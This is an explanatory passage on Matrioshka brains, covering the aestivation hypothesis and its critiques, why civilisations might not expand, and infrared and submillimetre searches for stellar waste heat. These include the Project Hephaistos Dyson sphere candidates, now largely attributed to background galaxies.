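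The expansion of the universe will cool the background radiation to a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10^-30 K in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now, and the mass-energy of the Earth could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. This is an extreme case, in which a civilisation would wait 100 quadrillion years for the heat of each erased bit to leave. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 K more realistic, and the universe will reach it in about 270 billion years. A joule could then erase a few hundred million times as many bits as it can now, which is still a strong reason to wait.

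A dormant civilisation that can convert matter directly into energy loses little by letting the stars burn, because a star radiates away less than a tenth of a percent of its mass over its lifetime. A galaxy occupied by such a civilisation could therefore look natural.

The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the calculation assumes waste entropy can go only into the background radiation. They point out that today's universe is full of things that are far from equilibrium and can absorb entropy.

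Take two bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and pushes the entropy into the cooler body, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max their entropy once they have evened out. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so waiting gains nothing.

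Waiting pays only after a civilisation has used up all such differences. If what remains is a reservoir with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, then the number of bits it can erase against a background at temperature T is

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

which grows roughly as 1/T when the background is very cold, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. Even then, a civilisation could enclose part of the background radiation in a box, let the rest cool, and use the difference between them. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it has no reason to aestivate until it controls and has fully exploited all the matter it can reach.

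This reply also counts against Matrioshka brains as a final design. A machine that radiates into open space releases entropy into an environment nobody controls, which is the one case where acting early does reduce the computation possible later. A patient civilisation that could switch off its star might do better to do so and save the fuel.

### Would nearly every civilisation do the same?

All these answers work only if they apply to almost every civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that if 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the paradox would be nearly as bad as before. Likewise, if 99 percent of a million civilisations stayed at home, the other 10,000 would still expand, and one may be enough to fill the galaxy. Lacki, in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, finds it unbelievable that a ban on expansion could hold across many alien societies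 for billions of years.

Ćirković and Bradbury reasonably reply that the physics of computation is the same everywhere and could push all civilisations in the same direction, whereas a hundred civilisations each destroying themselves in a separate war would require a hundred unrelated causes. They concede that the most controversial of their eight listed assumptions is that all advanced civilisations try to compute efficiently.

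But civilisations with the same incentive may not all act on it. Sandberg and colleagues accept that one unusual civilisation, or a group within it, would break the explanation, and that not every intelligent being is rational. They therefore propose that the first civilisation to spread could leave machines behind to stop anyone else from launching colonising probes. This saves the aestivation hypothesis, but requires that a very old, well-coordinated power already controls our region of space. It does not help Bradbury's original version, in which no civilisation bothers to expand, so none is present to stop others.

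Ćirković and Bradbury also appeal to history, counting no more than about two dozen empires against countless city-states. This comparison counts against their answer to the Fermi paradox, because two dozen empires would be enough to determine what the galaxy looks like, even if they were rare exceptions.

The universal rule would be easier to believe if there were fewer civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds that, given the scientific uncertainties, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy or even in the observable universe. But if we are alone, the rarity of intelligent life explains the silence without Matrioshka brains.

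### Why stop at one star?

Bradbury argues that communication delays would deter a Matrioshka brain from expanding to a second star, even though doing so would roughly double its computing capacity. Light takes about two days to cross a 30 K brain around the Sun and more than four years to reach the nearest star. Ćirković and Bradbury add that a highly integrated mind would gain nothing from scattering pieces of itself across the galaxy.

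How good this reply is depends on what the mind wants. Another star is of little use if it wants one connected train of thought, but helps if it wants more happy minds, more mathematics or almost anything else that separate copies can produce without talking to each other. Sandberg and colleagues draw the same distinction and think nearly all goals benefit from more resources. They also note that a digital mind could slow down or pause while it waits, so a journey of thousands of years need not feel long.

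Colonisation would also take relatively few resources. Earlier work by Armstrong and Sandberg found that one solar system's resources could launch colonising machines towards practically every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. Bennett and colleagues give a further reason to expand, arguing that even cold, inert matter is worth controlling as the background cools. Some minds may well stay at home because of the delay, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them would.

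If no Matrioshka brains exist, something must stop intelligence from reaching that stage, and Bradbury did not know what. The obstacle could lie ahead of us, in war or some limit on technology, or far behind us, in the origin of life or of intelligence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* concludes that the lack of any sign of other civilizations gives us no good reason to be pessimistic about our own survival.

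## Searches for the waste heat

A Matrioshka brain that never sends a signal still has to release its star's power as heat. Astronomers have searched for such heat since the 1980s without a confirmed detection, but nearly all the searches were for structures much warmer than the outer layers of Bradbury's design.

### What to look for

A complete brain hides its star. Only the outermost layer is visible from outside, so the brain looks like a single infrared source at that layer's temperature, and an observer could not tell from its spectrum how many layers, if any, are underneath. A partial brain leaves the star visible and adds an infrared excess, meaning more infrared light than the star alone would give.

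A surface at temperature T emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,900/T micrometres, with T in kelvin. The peak is at about 10 micrometres for 300 K, 100 micrometres for 30 K and 290 micrometres for 10 K. No single survey covers that range well, so anyone planning a search has to guess the machine's temperature.

### Hot or cold

Wright expects the waste heat to be warm because builders with little material can compute more by placing it close to the star, since a large shell's computing rate grows only as the fourth root of its mass. A panel at distance r receives power proportional to 1/r^2 and has a temperature proportional to 1/√r, so the number of bits it can erase per second falls as 1/r^1.5. Moving the panel from 1 au to 100 au cuts its computing rate about a thousandfold.

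Garrett accepts this arithmetic but doubts that mass is the scarce resource for an old civilisation. If energy is scarce, the priority is computation per joule, which favours cold machines. He proposes looking for "Slysh haloes", sparse swarms of thin panels where starlight warms a body to only 5 to 28 K, roughly 100 to 3,000 au from a star like the Sun. They are named after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient structures would run cold, with the 2.7 K background as the lower limit, and would appear as far-infrared or millimetre sources with no visible star.

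Garrett's distances do not match the radii of closed shells, because a free-floating body loses heat in every direction, while a closed shell reabsorbs the heat it radiates inward. At 172 au from the Sun, a free-floating body settles at about 21 K and a closed shell at 30 K.

Garrett points out that cold machines have to be large, and that lowering their temperature does not reduce the total power they give off. A two-sided radiator needs about 0.001 square metres per watt at 300 K, 11 at 30 K and 425 at 12 K. A colder machine gives off its heat at longer wavelengths and from a larger surface, so it can be brighter to a telescope working at those wavelengths. At 0.87 millimetres, a 10 K halo is fourteen times as bright as a 30 K halo of the same power.

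It is less clear whether anyone would build a sparse cold halo. Garrett assumes a film of 5 grams per square metre, about 4,000 times lighter than a centimetre-thick layer. A 12 K halo radiating 7 × 10^19 watts would then need about a fifth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. At 1 au, the same film would catch about a tenth of the Sun's light and erase more than 10,000 times as many bits per second. The cold halo would catch only a few ten-millionths of the light, so it would be an odd design for a civilisation short of energy.

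A shortage of energy is a better argument for a complete cold structure, or for cold machines that run on their own fuel. A complete 12 K swarm would need 0.4 Jupiter masses of film around the Sun, but only a fifth of an Earth mass around a very dim red star. Garrett's practical point holds either way, because nobody can know in advance which resource a civilisation would lack, and astronomers have already searched the warm end of the temperature range far more thoroughly.

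### Complete shells and whole galaxies

According to Wright, Richard Carrigan made the first thorough search in 2009. He used data from IRAS, a 1983 satellite that mapped 96 percent of the sky in the infrared and catalogued about 250,000 sources. Carrigan searched its spectra of the brighter sources for the smooth curve of a body at 100 to 600 K. He could have recognised a complete shell emitting as much power as the Sun up to about 1,000 light years away, a volume containing roughly a million Sun-like stars. After he removed objects with known signs of dusty stars, a few ambiguous candidates remained.

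Carrigan's search did not require a visible star, so it is one of the few that could find a complete brain. But the spectrometer measured wavelengths only up to about 23 micrometres, where a 30 K surface emits almost nothing. The search's range also falls to 100 light years for shells around stars with a hundredth of the Sun's output. Garrett mentions an earlier attempt by Timofeev, Kardashev and Promyslov, who in 2000 fitted curves for temperatures of 3 to 300 K to IRAS sources. None of the later searches Garrett lists looks for complete shells around single stars.

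In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues, including Wright, searched about 100,000 whole galaxies for waste heat with WISE, a later and much more sensitive infrared satellite. No galaxy was turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than 50 percent, but dust around newly formed stars can produce the same glow.

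That year, Garrett compared the infrared and radio output of 93 of the survey's reddest galaxies. Star formation produces both in a fairly steady ratio, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. The two were correlated, as expected for natural galaxies, and he concluded that civilisations using a whole galaxy's starlight are very rare or absent nearby. Neither study puts much of a limit on smaller numbers of Matrioshka brains. If one star in a hundred in a galaxy had one, the ordinary glow of dust would hide the extra heat.

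In 2016, Lacki searched the compact sources found by the Planck satellite, which mapped the sky at submillimetre and microwave wavelengths, for galaxies wrapped in material just above the temperature of the cosmic background. He reported his negative result in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*. By Garrett's brightness formula, a galaxy with twenty billion times the Sun's output, all re-emitted at 10 K, would exceed the catalogue's completeness limit out to roughly a billion light years.

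The same catalogue could reveal complete cold brains around single stars in our own galaxy, but nobody has searched it systematically for them. Garrett calculates that a 10 K shell with the Sun's output would stand out to about 8,000 light years. His figures imply a distance of about 3,000 light years for a 30 K shell, which is closer to Bradbury's design. Such a shell might already be in the catalogue, listed as something else. Planck blurs everything smaller than about a sixth of the full Moon's width, and the galaxy has many cold gas clouds that look similar at that resolution.

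### The Hephaistos candidates

The largest search of individual stars, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), looked for partial Dyson spheres. The researchers began with about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They compared each star's visible light from the Gaia satellite, near-infrared light from the ground-based survey 2MASS and mid-infrared light from WISE with models of a partly covered star. They tried to exclude young stars, which often have warm dust around them.

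Seven stars, labelled A to G, passed every test. All are M dwarfs, which are small, dim and red, and all appeared too bright at 12 and 22 micrometres. In the best-fitting models, the structures had temperatures of 100 to 275 K and intercepted 7 to 17 percent of the starlight.

This design cannot find a complete brain, because every star in the sample had to appear in Gaia's catalogue and a complete brain has no visible star. The more of its star a brain covers, the more likely it is to be missing from the sample. The search also misses machines much colder than 100 K. It rejected variable stars as possibly young, which could remove a real swarm whose larger pieces make the star flicker as they pass in front. It might also reject a nested brain with gaps, which would show several temperatures, because the models used only one.

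Dust was the first natural explanation to test. Collisions between planets can fill a system with warm dust, but astronomers had found discs this bright mostly around larger stars. The few known around M dwarfs come with a red glow from hydrogen, a sign that gas is still falling onto a young star. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) took spectra of A, D and three similar stars, H, I and J, whose WISE signals had been too weak for the original list. Four of the five showed no such glow, and I had a weak one that ordinary magnetic activity explains. The stars looked normal, which left the excess unexplained.

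Support has since grown for the explanation that the extra light comes from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE cannot resolve details smaller than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), so a star and a galaxy almost directly behind it appear as one source. The most likely sources of the extra light are hot dust-obscured galaxies, in which thick dust around a giant black hole that is pulling in matter absorbs the visible light and re-emits the energy as infrared. These galaxies are almost invisible to Gaia but bright in the two WISE bands that showed the excess.

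The first evidence came from radio observations in 2024, when Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources close to A, B and G, although M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves strong enough to detect. Sharper observations in 2025 showed that the source near G is the active core of a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. Most of the infrared light at 12 and 22 micrometres also came from the galaxy.

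In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other nine candidates. A blurred image still has a measurable centre, so they compared the centre of each WISE image with the star's Gaia position, and did the same for 155 ordinary M dwarfs. They also searched deeper visible and near-infrared images for faint neighbours. For candidate B, the 12-micrometre light is centred 2.8 arcseconds from the star but only half an arcsecond from the radio source. For candidate C, it is centred 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that is probably a galaxy.

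The clearest evidence comes from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which observed D and E in 2025. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere or debris disc at the fitted temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for JWST to separate from the star. The spectra confirm that the infrared sources are galaxies, whose light has travelled for roughly 7.5 billion years in one case and 4.5 billion in the other. At 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2 percent of the light, and neither star shows any clear excess of its own.

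| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Share of starlight | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Suggestive: radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Strong: infrared position matches a radio source |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Strong: infrared position matches a probable galaxy |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Confirmed by JWST |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Confirmed by JWST |
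| F | 176 K | 17% | Ambiguous: slight shift in position |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Confirmed by radio telescopes |
| H | 130 K | 10% | Ambiguous: faint object nearby |
| I | 99 K | 15% | Weak: no clear sign |
| J | 114 K | 6% | Ambiguous: faint objects nearby |

Three of the ten candidates therefore have a confirmed background galaxy, two have strong evidence for one, and Korn and colleagues now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten. The evidence of contamination is weak for candidate I, but that does not make it promising, because Ren and colleagues had put candidate D in the same weakest class before the JWST result appeared. The lack of a radio detection does not rule out a background galaxy either, since only 12 of 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies appear in radio surveys.

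Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies and judged that they could affect only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that this estimate counted too few stars. It gave each star a chance of about 1 in 80,000 of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, but applied that chance only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives two or three chance alignments. Some of those stars may have been detected at both wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars in the sample gives about 60 alignments. This is an overestimate, since other tests would have caught some of them, but it shows how easily a search for the strangest objects in a huge sample can turn up rare coincidences.

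It is still uncertain whether hot dust-obscured galaxies are common enough to account for the seven original candidates. There would have to be at least 0.5 per square degree of sky, or about 6 if each lies within an arcsecond of its candidate star. Existing counts give about 0.03, but they include only brighter examples, and most of the candidates are fainter. Zackrisson and colleagues think the number could plausibly rise tenfold for each magnitude fainter, a factor of 2.5 in brightness. Candidate E's galaxy also looks more like one forming stars rapidly than one dominated by a black hole, so several kinds of dusty galaxy may be involved.

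WISE measured E as about three times brighter at 22 micrometres than the JWST spectrum implies. Differences in how the two telescopes collected light from the extended galaxy or subtracted the background may contribute, but the cause is unknown. The discrepancy does not support a Dyson sphere, because JWST measured the star and galaxy together and would have included any light from such a sphere.

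### Searching in the cold

Garrett proposes starting the cold search with existing observations. Astronomers studying debris discs have measured hundreds of nearby stars at far-infrared and submillimetre wavelengths. The DEBRIS survey observed 446 stars and DUNES observed 133, both with the Herschel space telescope, while SONS observed 100 with the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope in Hawaii. He estimates that their data could reveal cold machines giving off about 10^20 watts. That is five million times humanity's power use but less than a millionth of the Sun's output, so even a very incomplete brain could be detectable.

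This is an estimate of what the data could show, and Garrett has not yet derived a limit for any star. The two Herschel surveys worked mainly at 100 and 160 micrometres, where a 12 K surface is faint. SONS observed at 850 micrometres, which is better suited to the coldest material, but it favoured stars already known or suspected to have discs, where dust is most likely to cause confusion.

A search for compact sources could also miss the 12 K zone around a Sun-like star because the zone would appear too large. At 33 light years, it would be nearly two arcminutes across and would spread its light over about fifty times the area that the Hawaiian telescope covers at once. Around a dim M dwarf at the same distance, the zone would be only about four arcseconds across, which is one reason Garrett prefers M dwarfs as targets.

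Dust in discs, gas clouds or distant galaxies would again be the main source of false alarms, so Garrett lists signs that could distinguish it from machines. The most direct sign is the shape of the spectrum. Dust grains are small compared with submillimetre waves and radiate them poorly, so their brightness drops steeply at long wavelengths. The brightness of broad opaque panels would fall more gradually. A builder could defeat this test by choosing a surface that radiates unevenly across wavelengths, and Garrett considers no single sign decisive.

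Cold gas clouds emit at the characteristic wavelengths of molecules such as carbon monoxide, which there is no reason to expect from a machine. Dust discs often reflect visible starlight, but panels need not. A halo of panels should also spread over a wide region, whereas debris usually collects in a belt. The halo should grow colder with distance from its star in a predictable way, but dust follows a similar pattern, so temperature helps only in combination with the spectrum. For a complete cold shell, the absence of any source in the Gaia, 2MASS or WISE catalogues would also be a clue.

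Motion is the most useful sign for ruling out galaxies like those that misled Project Hephaistos, because a real halo moves across the sky with its star while a background galaxy stays fixed. The test takes much longer for a complete shell, which has no visible star to compare it with. At 330 light years, a shell moving sideways at 5 kilometres per second would shift by a hundredth of an arcsecond a year, and Garrett expects that confirming the movement with ALMA, a large array of radio dishes in Chile, could take a decade or two.
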